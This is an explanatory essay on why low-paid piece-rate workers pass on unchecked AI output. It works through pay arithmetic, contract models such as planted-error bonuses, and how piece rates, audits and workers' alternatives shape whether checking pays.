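# Why low-paid workers pass on unchecked AI output, and which pay and audit rules change that

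## The worker's choice between checking and passing on

A piece rate is a fixed payment per finished item, however long the item takes. Much low-paid online work is paid this way, including product descriptions paid by the word, image labels paid by the image, and translations and summaries paid by the document. A chatbot can now produce a plausible version of most such items in seconds, but checking one still takes minutes, and the piece rate pays nothing for that time. So many times an hour, the worker has to decide whether to check an item or pass it on unchecked. If an unchecked item is wrong, most of the harm falls on other people, such as the client who publishes a summary or the reader who believes it.

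The best-known marketplace for work of this kind was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Kauffman (2026), who relied on it as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. A buyer posted tasks with a price on each, and a worker took one, did it and submitted it. As Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* explained to buyers, the worker got no money until the buyer approved the submission or a preset review period ran out. A worker using a chatbot to summarize an article pastes the article in, copies the summary out and submits it. The worker can check the summary before submitting it, but the buyer cannot see whether that happened.

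Verification is the work of checking AI output for errors and correcting them. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, interprets earlier research as showing that effort has shifted from writing the first draft to validating and debugging. This shift creates what economists call moral hazard, the problem that arises when a worker must make an effort that the payer cannot see. Verification is close to a pure case of it, because whenever the AI got an item right, the checked and unchecked versions are identical.

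Quality shading is a common response to moral hazard. The worker still delivers the item but lowers the aspects of quality that the payer does not measure. An experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) suggests that people readily adjust quality depending on who is grading. Participants wrote image captions, and those graded by an AI produced just as much, but their quality was lower by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation (the usual spread between captions). They also used more outside help, but that tended to improve captions, so it does not explain the drop. The result concerns care in writing, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone checked AI text.

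Workers often sell through an outsourcing chain, a series of firms and contractors between the person who does the work and the final buyer. For example, a freelancer might sell to an agency that sells to a publisher. Each firm in the chain sees the item but not how long the worker spent on it.

### Three things that are easy to confuse

Using AI, failing to check its output, and delivering an error are separate events, and each is only weak evidence of the others, though people tend to infer one from another. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a formula that distinguishes them. Let p be the probability that the AI's output is wrong and q the probability that the worker, at a given level of effort, finds and fixes the error. The delivered item is then wrong with probability p(1 − q), because a delivered error requires both a mistake by the AI and a miss by the worker.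 Using AI introduces the risk p, and skipping the check sets q to zero.

With p at 5%, a worker who never checks delivers five wrong items in every hundred on average, and a worker who checks every item and catches 60% of errors delivers two. A buyer who finds a wrong item therefore cannot tell which kind of worker sent it. A count of workers who use AI does not measure q either.

de Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop*, makes the same point about blame. ("Workslop" is office slang for AI-generated work that looks adequate and lacks substance.) The same hollow document can come from someone who put in no effort or from someone who tried hard without enough time or knowledge of the subject. Among the evidence de Fine Licht reports is a representative survey of full-time desk workers in the United States by Liebscher and colleagues, in which 52.5% admitted to having passed on AI output that,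 by their own judgement, showed little effort, was poor or did not help. That is a striking figure, but the question joins effort and quality with an "or", so the answer cannot reveal how many of these people skipped a check. Nor were they a sample of piece-rate workers.

### A fifty-cent summary

In a hypothetical example, a buyer pays a worker $0.50 per summary. Producing a summary with AI takes one minute, and checking it takes four more. The AI makes an error in 5% of summaries, and checking catches every error. The buyer notices 20% of the errors that reach them and refuses to pay for those summaries. There are always more summaries to do.

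Without checking, the worker finishes 60 an hour. The chance that an item is wrong and the buyer notices is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, so the hour brings in

60 × $0.50 × 0.99 = $29.70.

With checking, the worker finishes 12 an hour, all of them correct, and earns

12 × $0.50 = $6.00.

Refusing to pay for bad items barely narrows this gap. Even if the AI got every item wrong, the buyer would notice only a fifth of the errors, and a worker who didn't check would still earn $24 an hour.

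Suppose the buyer could also charge a fine F for each error noticed, on top of withholding the 50 cents. The fine that makes the two hours equal solves

60 × ($0.495 − 0.01 × F) = $6.00,

which gives F = $39.50, or 79 times the piece rate. The general version is short. Take the share of total working time that goes on checking (here 4/5), divide it by the chance that an unchecked item leads to a noticed error (here 1/100), subtract one, and multiply by the piece rate. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter.

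| Change to the example | Unchecked, per hour | Checked, per hour | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $29.70 | $6.00 | $39.50 |
| Piece rate doubles to $1.00 | $59.40 | $12.00 | $79.00 |
| Buyer notices every error | $28.50 | $6.00 | $7.50 |
| Check takes one minute | $29.70 | $15.00 | $24.50 |
| AI errs on 1% of items | $29.94 | $6.00 | $199.50 |
| Two middlemen each pass back half of complaints | $29.93 | $6.00 | $159.50 |

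Most of the gain in the worker's incentive to check comes from better detection. A higher piece rate alone adds nothing, because it raises the rewards for speed and care in the same proportion. A more accurate AI makes checking harder to pay for, a result developed at length in formal contract models. The last row shows the effect of the outsourcing chain. If the final buyer still notices 20% of errors but only a quarter of the complaints reach the worker, the worker faces consequences for only 5% of errors.

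Nothing in the example requires laziness or misplaced faith in the machine. The worker knows the error rate exactly. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the general condition for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone. A rational person accepts whenever

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort cost ÷ stakes,

where the stakes are the reward for a correct answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. The last term is always positive, so there is a band in which the person would do better than the AI and still sensibly defers to it. This is overreliance (accepting wrong AI output when one's own check would have done better), and here it arises under full information. In the summary example the band swallows everything. Four minutes at $6 an hour cost 40 cents, while an error costs the worker 50 cents one time in five, or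 10 cents on average. Forty divided by ten is four, and no two probabilities can differ by more than one.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives the worker a wider choice: doing the task by hand, passing on AI output unchecked, or first checking it to a chosen depth. In this model too, unbiased workers may skip checks, because success is worth less to them than to the institution. In the paper's illustration, the difference between a successful task and a failed one is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. The paper also finds that a slight difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check fully and the other not at all. The worker in the fifty-cent summary example switches just as abruptly, passing on unchecked output at a fine of $39 and checking it at $40. Someone who checks in one minute would switch at $24.50,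 so a buyer who raised the fine gradually would see the fast checkers start checking first.

### Hourly pay, quotas, scarce work and reputation

If the same worker earns $6 an hour with no target, they make no extra money by skipping the check or by doing it. Checking is still tedious, but conscience, habit or the boss's instructions are enough to make many people do it.

A quota brings the problem back if it leaves too little time for checking. At 20 summaries an hour, generating them takes 20 minutes. The remaining 40 minutes are enough for ten checks, so half the summaries must go out unread. Any quota above 12 forces workers to skip some checks, even if the manager who set it didn't realize this. De Fine Licht lists workload and pacing among the things that managers control and workers mostly do not. An unchecked item produced under such a quota is therefore poor evidence about the worker's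 diligence.

When work is scarce, a smaller fine is enough to make checking worthwhile. If only 12 summaries an hour are available, a worker who skips checking finishes in 12 minutes with $5.94, while one who checks takes the full hour and gets $6.00. Checking brings in only six cents more for 48 extra minutes of work, so the break-even fine depends on what else the worker could earn in that time. At $3 an hour, it falls to $19.50. If the worker could earn nothing else and does not mind the effort, no fine is necessary.

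The effect of scarce work depends on how the platform hands it out, though. Textbroker, which sells text written to order, offers its open assignments first come, first served at a fixed price per word. A worker who stops to check may find the next order gone, and so again has a reason to rush even though there is too little work to go round.

Reputation can serve the same purpose as a fine. Suppose the platform closes an account at the first noticed error. A worker who skips checking will last 100 items on average, or 100 minutes, and earn about $49.50. The same 100 minutes of checked work earn $10. So checking is worthwhile only if keeping the account is worth more than $39.50 to the worker, the same figure as before. If work through the account pays $1 an hour more than the next best job, the worker has to expect about 40 more hours of it.

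Mechanical Turk had a milder version of this. Workers whose work was rejected went unpaid for the time spent, and their approval rating on the platform fell. CloudResearch's *rejecting workers* warned buyers that a lower rating could shut a worker out of future studies. Amazon told buyers that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating", but it also advised them to reject only work that clearly showed no effort, and not to punish a worker who had simply misunderstood what they wanted. That advice was humane, and it relied on buyers being able to recognize no-effort work. In an essay on offices, Fahn and Li, two economists at the University of Hong Kong, argue that length, polish and coherence used to be rough signals of effort, but that AI now produces them without that effort. A fluent summary that nobody read before submission does not look like spam, so buyers following Amazon's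 guidance would usually have approved it.

### Where low pay comes in

The level of pay matters as well as its form, even though the break-even fine rises and falls with the piece rate. A low income changes the worker's situation in ways that the hourly comparison leaves out.

The most direct reason workers pass on unchecked output is that badly paid workers have little to lose. The threat of losing an account carries no weight if the next one pays as well. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) build their model in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* around this. A "good job" pays a rent, which is money beyond what the worker would need to accept the job, and the fear of losing that rent keeps the worker careful. A "bad job" pays no rent and requires only minimal effort. They assume that AI makes passable work easier by more than it does careful work, so firms have to pay a larger premium for care. Where workers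 have poor alternatives, firms in the model may give up on care and offer bad jobs.

A fine of $39.50 would also be hard to collect, since it is more than six and a half hours' pay for the worker who checks. Fahn and colleagues assume limited liability, meaning that a worker's pay cannot fall below zero, and this is roughly true of low-paid freelancers. Textbroker's *ai usage* page requires authors to revise and fact-check any part that AI helped to make. The listed sanctions are refusal of the order, revoked payment, demotion to a lower star level and termination of the account. These all take away money or work the author would otherwise have had, but none takes money the author already has. A buyer who cannot fine workers can raise the fee instead, but that is expensive at the example's rate of detection. When work is scarce and the worker's time is worth $6 an hour, the fee for a summary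 would have to reach $40 before the fear of forfeiting it justified a check that costs 40 cents.

Low pay also pushes people to finish more items. Someone who needs $60 a day can earn it in ten hours of checked work or about two hours of unchecked work. Doubling the piece rate cuts the checked day to five hours. Checking still takes about five times as long, but a careful day is now short enough to live with. This is the best argument I can construct for higher piece rates on their own, and it depends on the worker having a daily earnings target and some wish to do the job properly. Kauffman, who needed work from home after a serious illness, disputes the claim that Mechanical Turk workers chose to accept low pay and writes of having had no meaningful choice. That testimony bears on the pressure workers face, but it is about pay and alternatives and doesn't discuss checking AI output.

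### Paying for what the buyer can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employment contracts pay a flat wage even when good measures of output exist. Their answer assumes that a worker has limited attention to divide among several tasks, so paying for one task draws attention away from the others. If volume is easy to measure and quality is not, a piece rate tends to increase volume and reduce quality.

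Their sharpest result concerns a building contractor. Some of the contractor's work is measurable, such as finishing on time, and some is not, such as attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some of the unmeasurable part, and the contractor will do a certain amount of work without extra reward and does not mind how it is divided. Under a flat fee, the homeowner can ask for a sensible split and get it. With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, the contractor puts all the effort into speed, because only speed earns extra pay. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though finishing on time is valuable and measurable.

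In the fifty-cent example, a minute spent generating summaries earns 49.5 cents. A four-minute check removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 50 cents, which saves the worker half a cent on average, or about an eighth of a cent per minute. A minute of generating is therefore worth about 400 times as much to the worker as a minute of checking. At the same piece rate, the gap was smaller before chatbots, because workers had to read an article to summarise it and so did part of the checking as they wrote.

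Holmstrom and Milgrom did not rule out piece rates. They observed that manufacturers who use them often monitor quality closely as well. They also thought their theory could explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. In the theory, strong incentives suit contractors who own the asset that their work builds up or runs down. For a freelancer with a byline, I take that asset to be the writer's reputation. Careless articles damage it, so the writer has a private reason to take care, and payment by the word does less harm. An anonymous worker at the far end of an outsourcing chain is also paid by the piece, but the reputation at risk belongs to the agency or the publisher. The model recommends a flat wage when the worker builds up an asset that somebody else owns.

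According to the theory, a buyer can also either reward the neglected activity, which requires some way of measuring it, or weaken the reward for the competing one. Fahn and Li recommend the first approach, urging firms to treat catching a subtle error as a path to promotion. That advice assumes a career ladder, which crowd workers do not have.

### When skipping the check is right

Leaving an item unchecked is not always a failure, because some errors are not worth the time it takes to catch them. Factories face an equivalent choice with incoming parts, and Michel Baudin's *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) restates a rule for it from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is above that number, it inspects every part, and if the share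 is below, it inspects none.

If the worker's time is worth $6 an hour, a four-minute check of the summary costs 40 cents. One check in twenty finds an error, so each error caught costs $8. If a wrong summary does $2 of damage (a shopper reads that a lamp is beige when it is cream), skipping the check is efficient, and a buyer who insisted on checks would be wasting money. If it does $100 of damage, skipping is a loss to everyone except the worker who skips. A worker on a piece rate behaves the same way in both cases, but only the second is under-verification, which means checking less than would be worthwhile once losses to buyers and readers are counted.

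A low wage makes checks cheaper for society, so more of them are worth doing. If the checker's time is worth $30 an hour, a check costs $2 and the threshold for checking rises to $40 of damage per error.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes a fine that would make the worker's choice match Deming's. The fine multiplied by the probability of an audit should equal the damage from a defect, so if the buyer notices one error in five, the penalty must be five times the damage. At the $8 threshold, the penalty is $40, made up of the $39.50 break-even fine and the 50 cents withheld. A worker facing this penalty would check only the summaries worth checking, if the buyer could collect it.

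Deming's rule applies only roughly to text. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* says the rule requires, among other things, that the firm tests the final product before it leaves and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. A summary often reaches the reader without a final test. If there is one, such as an editor who checks every figure anyway, the worker's check partly duplicates it and skipping is easier to defend. De Fine Licht reaches a similar conclusion on ethical grounds, arguing that poor AI work is wrong when the burden it puts on others is substantial, avoidable and not redundant, and permissible when the harm is minor or the working conditions make it unavoidable.

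The cost of a defect is also the hardest number in the rule to estimate. Baudin notes that damage to reputation is the largest part of it and that defects do more harm the further downstream they surface. In an outsourcing chain, the worker who decides whether to check may know less about this cost than anyone else. For example, a worker may be asked to summarize an article about a drug without being told whether the summary will fill space on a web page or go into a leaflet for patients.

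## Contract models: why checking costs more to buy as AI improves

A buyer who cannot collect a large fine can try to make careful work worthwhile by paying only for items that turn out right. Economists have built contract models to work out what that costs, and in most of them the same amount of checking costs the buyer more as the AI gets more reliable. Most of the models assume that workers use AI, then predict what a self-interested worker would do with its output and what a buyer would have to pay to change that. The models are theoretical, so they provide no evidence on how many workers use AI or skip the check.

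### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper on what it costs to keep reviewers attentive. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of the paper, AI tools tend to fail rarely and unpredictably, so reviewers spend most of their effort on output that was right anyway, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply as the tools become more reliable. The worry that people become less attentive when AI does most of the work is older. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, an article about work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, gives the example of drivers who get lazy about checking their mirrors once the car does most of the driving.

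The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the model that Qichuan Yin, Ziwei Su and Shuangning Li present in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, which covers Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, e is also the probability of catching an error when there is one, and the effort costs the worker e²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The buyer pays R for every correct item. An item is correct unless the AI errs and the worker misses it, so the worker's expected gain is

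R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate pR and raises the cost at the rate e. The worker stops where the two are equal, at

e = pR.

To get an effort of 0.5, at which the worker catches half the errors, the buyer must set R at 0.5/p, which is 10 when the AI errs on 5% of items and 50 when it errs on 1%. The average payment per task is a little lower, at 9.75 and 49.75, because the buyer does not pay for items that are still wrong after the worker's check. The effort costs the worker only 0.125 in either case.

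Nearly all of this money pays for items that the AI got right. At an error rate of 5%, a worker who passes everything unread collects 9.50 per task, and one who checks collects 9.75. At 1%, the figures are 49.50 and 49.75. Checking adds only 0.25 in each case, but the buyer has to pay the rest too because it cannot tell an item the worker corrected from one that was already right. At the 5% error rate, charging the worker 9.50 up front for the right to do the task would solve the problem. But low-paid workers cannot afford that, and Yin, Su and Li rule out payments below zero.

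The result does not depend on the cost curve. Yin, Su and Li prove that if pay is linear in accuracy and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least a constant divided by p. For the same reason, the break-even fine in the fifty-cent summary example rose about fivefold when the error rate fell from 5% to 1%.

Bastani and Cachon expect rational firms to respond by delaying advanced AI, by relying on the AI entirely and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The formulas above can justify deliberately choosing a worse AI. Suppose a wrong item costs the buyer 5,000. With an AI that errs on 1% of items, full effort from the worker costs 100 per item, while leaving the errors in costs 50 on average, so the buyer goes without checking. With an AI that errs on 5%, unchecked errors would cost 250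 per item on average, but full effort costs only 20. The worse AI with a careful worker therefore costs the buyer 20 per item, compared with 50 for the better AI without checking.

Checking is far cheaper to buy when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose errors still average 5%, but they all fall on a tenth of the items, and everyone knows which tenth. The AI is wrong on half of those items, so a payment of 1 per correct item is enough to get an effort of 0.5. The buyer then pays an average of 0.075 per task across all items, instead of 9.75. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative concludes that organizations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

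In this model, the effort worth making falls as the AI improves. If an error does damage D and the error rate is p, that effort is pD. For damage of 10, it is 0.5 at a 5% error rate and 0.1 at 1%. Setting R, the payment per correct item, equal to D produces the right effort in both cases, so the payment stays at 10. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which the worker divides limited capacity between doing each project well and doing more projects. As long as workers judge the AI correctly, a better AI improves the joint result, because they sensibly move effort from care to volume.

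That answers the claim that pay must rise without limit, but accuracy pay can still cost the buyer far more than it saves. If an error does damage of 10, the buyer would pay 9.75 per task to avoid 0.25 of damage at a 5% error rate, and 9.91 to avoid 0.01 at a 1% rate, so no buyer would offer it in either case. Leaving base pay aside, accuracy pay is worth offering only if an error does damage of more than (1 − p)/p², where p is the error rate. That threshold is 380 at a 5% error rate and 9,900 at 1%. Yet a check at half effort prevents enough damage to justify the worker's effort once an error does damage of more than 5 at the 5% rate, or 25 at the 1% rate. When damage is between 5 and 380 at the 5% rate, or between 25 and 9,900 at the 1% rate, the check is worth doing but the buyer will not pay for it. This under-verification covers a wider range of damage as the AI improves.

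### Gold questions, agreement checks and cleverer formulas

Few buyers can afford to check every item, so many test workers by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the buyer already knows. This saves the buyer time but does not reduce what the buyer must pay for careful work. If one task in ten is gold and only gold tasks earn accuracy pay, the reward for each has to be ten times as large, so the average payment at a 1% error rate is still 49.75 per task. But the AI does as well on gold questions as on other tasks, so a worker who submits its output unread will answer 20 gold questions without a mistake about 82% of the time if the AI errs on 1% of items, and 36% of the time if it errs on 5%.

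Agreement checks, which pay workers for matching other workers' answers, have the same weakness, because people who submit accurate AI output mostly agree with each other. Yin, Su and Li treat the other workers as independent. If the workers all use the same chatbot, agreement is an even weaker test, because they will also agree on its mistakes.

A more complex formula might do better, such as one in which pay climbs steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Yin, Su and Li prove a weaker bound for any rule based on accuracy alone, including gold questions and agreement checks. Under these rules, a risk-neutral worker's expected pay must be at least a constant times log(1/p). When the AI is good, effort improves accuracy only slightly, so pay must rise steeply with accuracy to make the effort worthwhile. At accuracy x, this requires a slope proportional to 1/(1 − x), and adding up that slope as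 x approaches 1 gives a logarithm.

With the same cost curve and an effort of 0.5, the bound works out at 0.25 × ln(1/p), or 0.75 at a 5% error rate and 1.15 at 1%. It rises by about 0.17 each time the error rate halves. It never stops rising, so the theorem is right that pay diverges, but at any error rate a buyer is likely to meet it is a modest sum. (It is also only a minimum, and a real pay rule may cost much more.)

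The proof requires one pay schedule to sustain the effort at every error rate, from a hopeless AI to a nearly perfect one. That is a reasonable requirement for a platform that sets its rates once and does not know which model its workers use. But a buyer who knows p, and can write a contract for it, can pay less than the bound. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of items, and the buyer pays 82 for a batch of 100 if every item is correct and nothing otherwise. The worker's best choice is again an effort of 0.5 on each item. The average payment is 49.75 per batch, or about 0.50 per item. This works because a batch of 100 contains one AI error on average, so making the effort raises the worker's chance of being paid from 37% to 61%.

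Under this contract, even a worker who made the effort would earn nothing for four batches in ten, and the buyer would have to check all 100 items to know whether to pay. More refined contracts use the whole record of results. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) studies hidden effort by companies that sell AI services. It derives optimal contracts from likelihood ratios, which measure how much better the results so far fit one hidden action than another.

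The table shows the average payment per task needed to get an effort of 0.5 from the worker under each rule. As before, the units are set so that this effort costs the worker 0.125.

| Pay rule | AI errs on 5% | AI errs on 1% | AI errs on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per correct item | 9.75 | 49.75 | 499.75 |
| Minimum for one accuracy-based schedule that works at every error rate | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
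| Bonus for a perfect batch (20, 100 or 1,000 items) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bonus for catching planted errors | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Planting errors on purpose

The last row is Yin, Su and Li's own remedy. In a planted-error task (they call it a sentinel task), the buyer deliberately shows the worker a wrong AI suggestion for an item whose answer the buyer already has. Each task has a probability ρ of being planted, and the worker does not know which ones are. Correcting a planted error earns a bonus b. The worker's expected gain from effort is ρbe − e²/2, so the best choice is

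e = ρb.

The AI's error rate no longer affects the worker's effort or bonuses. If 5% of tasks are planted and the bonus is 10, the worker makes an effort of 0.5, catches half the planted errors and earns an average of 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task in bonuses, whether the AI errs on 5% of items or on 1%. Under accuracy pay, the same 0.25 depended on effort, but the buyer also paid for the items that the AI got right. A planted error is in effect a gold question that a worker always fails by passing on the AI output unread.

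The AI now looks less reliable to the worker than it is. If the buyer plants mistakes in 5% of tasks and the AI's natural error rate is 1%, about 6% of the suggestions the worker sees are wrong. The buyer can discard the planted mistakes afterwards, and so gets the attentiveness that Bastani and Cachon associate with an unreliable AI without having to use one.

A worker who does not mind risk would put in the same effort for any plant rate ρ and bonus b whose product is 0.5. Most low-paid workers presumably do mind risk, and Yin, Su and Li's formula allows for this by replacing b with the worker's utility from b. If utility is the square root of money, planting errors in 5% of tasks requires a bonus of 100 and costs 2.50 per task, while planting them in 25% of tasks requires a bonus of only 4 and costs 0.50. Frequent small bonuses are therefore much cheaper than rare large ones, although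 workers spend time on each planted task that the buyer did not need to send out.

Yin, Su and Li also calculate how to divide a budget when the buyer wants labels for a statistical estimate. For a fixed rate of planted errors and a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best design spends as much on bonuses as on base pay. They tested their full method, which also chooses which items to send for labeling, on data from an American post-election survey and on protein data. For equally precise estimates, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. The workers were simulated to behave as the model assumes, so the savings are not evidence about how real people respond to planted errors.

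The scheme also requires the buyer to control the AI whose output the worker sees. A labeling company can do this if its own software suggests the labels, but a buyer of written summaries can't if the freelancer uses a personal chatbot. Yin, Su and Li propose that such buyers add items on which the AI is known to fail, though they admit that this is less ideal because it can distort the mix of tasks. The buyer would also have to keep updating these items, because questions that last year's chatbot got wrong may be easy for this year's, and workers on one platform may use half a dozen different chatbots.

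Even when the buyer controls the AI, a worker can paste each item into a second chatbot and check only the items where the two disagree. The second chatbot will usually get the planted items right, so the worker catches nearly all of them with little effort. In the example, this roughly doubles the bonus bill, to almost 0.50 per task. The method misses natural errors whenever both chatbots make the same mistake, but the buyer would see excellent scores on the planted items and might conclude that the worker was reading carefully.

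Planted errors also have to look like real ones. If they are more obvious, workers can earn the bonuses by skimming. Yin, Su and Li suggest either altering the AI's answers or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in bulk, while reused mistakes are more natural but limited in number.

Finally, the bonus pays only for the checking, not the rest of the job. In the example, the worker gains 0.25 in bonuses at an effort cost of 0.125, which leaves 0.125 per task. If the worker could earn the equivalent of 0.40 elsewhere in the same time, base pay has to supply at least 0.275. The buyer's saving is also a loss for the worker, who would have been 9.50 per task better off under accuracy pay at a 5% error rate. No buyer would really have paid that much, but the difference shows that the remedy solves the buyer's problem and does nothing about low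 pay.

### Good jobs and bad jobs

A firm may also decide that care is not worth buying. Fahn and colleagues model that decision, and their good and bad jobs can be worked through in numbers. A worker chooses high or low effort, at a cost of cH or cL. High effort always gives a good result, worth y to the firm, while low effort gives one with probability q and otherwise produces nothing of value. The firm sees only the result and cannot pay less than zero, so the strongest incentive available is a wage w for a good result and nothing for a bad one. The worker makes the high effort if

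w − cH ≥ qw − cL, which means w ≥ (cH − cL)/(1 − q).

If high effort means checking AI output and low effort means passing it on unchecked, then 1 − q is the AI's error rate. This is the contracting paradox again, because the extra cost of checking is divided by the chance that skipping it will show. Fahn and colleagues, however, hold q fixed and assume that AI lowers the cost of low effort, cL, by more than the cost of high effort, cH. They add that a model in which AI raises q would behave very similarly.

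Suppose y = 100, q = 0.8, and the worker's outside option (the value of the next best alternative) is 0. Before AI, high effort costs the worker 10 and low effort costs 6. To get high effort, the firm must pay a wage of 4/0.2 = 20, which leaves it a profit of 80 and the worker a gain of 10. With low effort, the firm can pay a flat wage of 6 and make 0.8 × 100 − 6 = 74. It therefore offers the good job, with the wage of 20.

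AI then cuts the cost of careful work to 9 and of careless work to 3. At the old wage of 20, the worker would gain 11 from careful work and 13 from careless work, so he would stop being careful. To prevent that, the firm would have to pay 6/0.2 = 30, and its profit would drop to 70. A flat wage of 3 for careless work leaves a profit of 77, so the firm switches to the bad job. Its profit has fallen from 80 to 77 and the worker's gain from 10 to nothing, although AI has made both kinds of work easier. Careful work would have given the two of them 91 to share.

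A firm that foresaw this would not want the AI, but Fahn and colleagues argue that it often has no choice, because workers can use a chatbot quietly and are better off doing so at any given wage. They cite a 2025 survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions, while employees at over 90% of firms used personal AI tools for work. The figures they quote cover whether workers use AI but not whether they check its output.

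Workers with better alternatives fare quite differently under the same assumptions.

| Worker's outside option | Before AI | Firm's profit | Worker's gain | After AI | Firm's profit | Worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good job | 80 | 10 | Bad job | 77 | 0 |
| 6 | Good job | 80 | 10 | Bad job | 71 | 6 |
| 8 | Good job | 80 | 10 | Good job | 70 | 21 |
| 25 | Good job | 65 | 25 | Good job | 66 | 25 |

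(The worker's gain here is the wage minus the cost of effort, before subtracting the outside option.)

When the worker's outside option is above 7, the firm keeps paying for care, and AI raises the amount it must pay. Even a bad job has to match what the worker could get elsewhere, so offering one saves the firm less when the worker has good alternatives. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe the same effect in a better-paid industry. AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the premium that workers earn.

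In this model, workers with poor alternatives lose the premium that careful work used to earn. Fahn and colleagues also let those alternatives depend on the labor market. When good jobs become less profitable, firms post fewer vacancies and unemployed workers find it harder to get a job. This worsens workers' alternatives, which favors bad jobs further. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that measures such as unemployment benefits can raise total output as well as protect workers, because better alternatives keep good jobs profitable for firms.

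The model fits piecework imperfectly. A bad job in the model pays a flat wage, while a crowd worker earns nothing for a rejected item. The firm in the model also knowingly chooses careless work and accepts that a fifth of it will fail. In an outsourcing chain, the agency may make that choice and then sell the result to a client as careful work.

### Small differences in checking ability

Workers also differ in how well they check AI output. In the model by Huang and colleagues, even a slight difference in this ability can change how someone works. In their example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and a person working by hand succeeds 75% of the time. A worker who spots an AI error redoes the task by hand.

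In one example, two quick workers each need 1 unit of effort to do a task by hand. At full effort, one would catch 41% of the AI's errors and the other 42%. With the paper's default numbers, the weaker checker does the task by hand. The stronger one is just good enough at checking to prefer using the AI, and checks its output at about three quarters of full effort. This lowers the stronger checker's success rate slightly, from 75% to 74.3%, and the employer loses a little as well.

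The sudden jump in this model is between working by hand and using AI with a check. Slower workers would use AI in any case, and their threshold is for whether to check at all. If the task costs 2.5 units by hand, a worker who could catch less than about 26% of errors at full effort does not check. Above that level, checking rises from zero quickly but smoothly. A worker who could catch 33% of errors checks at 37% of full effort, and one who could catch 41% checks at 57%. In piecework, whether checking rises smoothly depends on the task. If workers can't check a summary without first reading the whole article, a little checking achieves nothing, and the change from not checking to checking is abrupt again.

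As the AI improves, these slower workers must be able to catch a larger share of its errors for it to be worthwhile to start checking, so fewer of them have a reason to check. When the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 95%, the threshold rises to 71% of errors, and at a 99% success rate it reaches 93%. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds a related result in a special case where AI can fully replace skill. Effort jumps at the level of AI reliability where the worker's trust in the AI flips.

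A single bonus for everyone will therefore be more than some workers need and too little for others. Huang and colleagues find that a fixed reward has uneven effects, and that rewards tailored to each worker can do better. They also consider paying workers directly for checking where the employer can observe it, which makes more of them check. For remote workers, the employer would have to record time spent on sources or require notes on what they checked, both of which are easier to fake than a corrected error.

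### What the models take for granted

All the figures above are based on the assumptions that workers know the relevant probabilities, maximize their own gain and take no pleasure in doing the job well. Each assumption is doubtful, and relaxing them does not always change the figures in the same direction.

Workers seldom know the AI's error rate, so under accuracy pay their effort depends on what they believe it to be. If the true rate is 5% and the worker thinks it is 1%, a payment of 10 per correct item produces an effort of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Qi and Wang show that this overconfidence can undo their otherwise positive result. Workers who overrate the AI withdraw too much effort, and over some range a more capable system makes joint performance worse. Workers who underrate it put too much effort into each project, so joint performance still improves as the AI gets better, but more slowly.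 This is again a model, and it does not establish which mistake is more common.

Both kinds of mistake are plausible. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people judge AI too much by what would be hard or easy for a human. If so, someone who watches a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may trust it too little on harder tasks that it does well, while seeing it handle a difficult question may lead them to trust it too much on an easy one. Experience may not correct these beliefs, because a worker who passes everything on unread discovers errors only when a buyer complains, and most buyers in the fifty-cent example never do.

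Planted errors can motivate a worker to check even if the worker is completely wrong about the AI's accuracy, an advantage that Yin, Su and Li do not emphasize. The worker needs to know only the plant rate and the bonus, both of which the buyer can announce.

Assuming that workers calculate rationally is a bigger simplification for planted errors than it looks. At a plant rate of 5% and an effort of 0.5, a worker earns a bonus once every 40 tasks on average. The worker in the model chooses an effort in advance and keeps it up between bonuses. Real people get tired and may go by what happened in the last ten items. Only experiments can show whether such bonuses change what people do.

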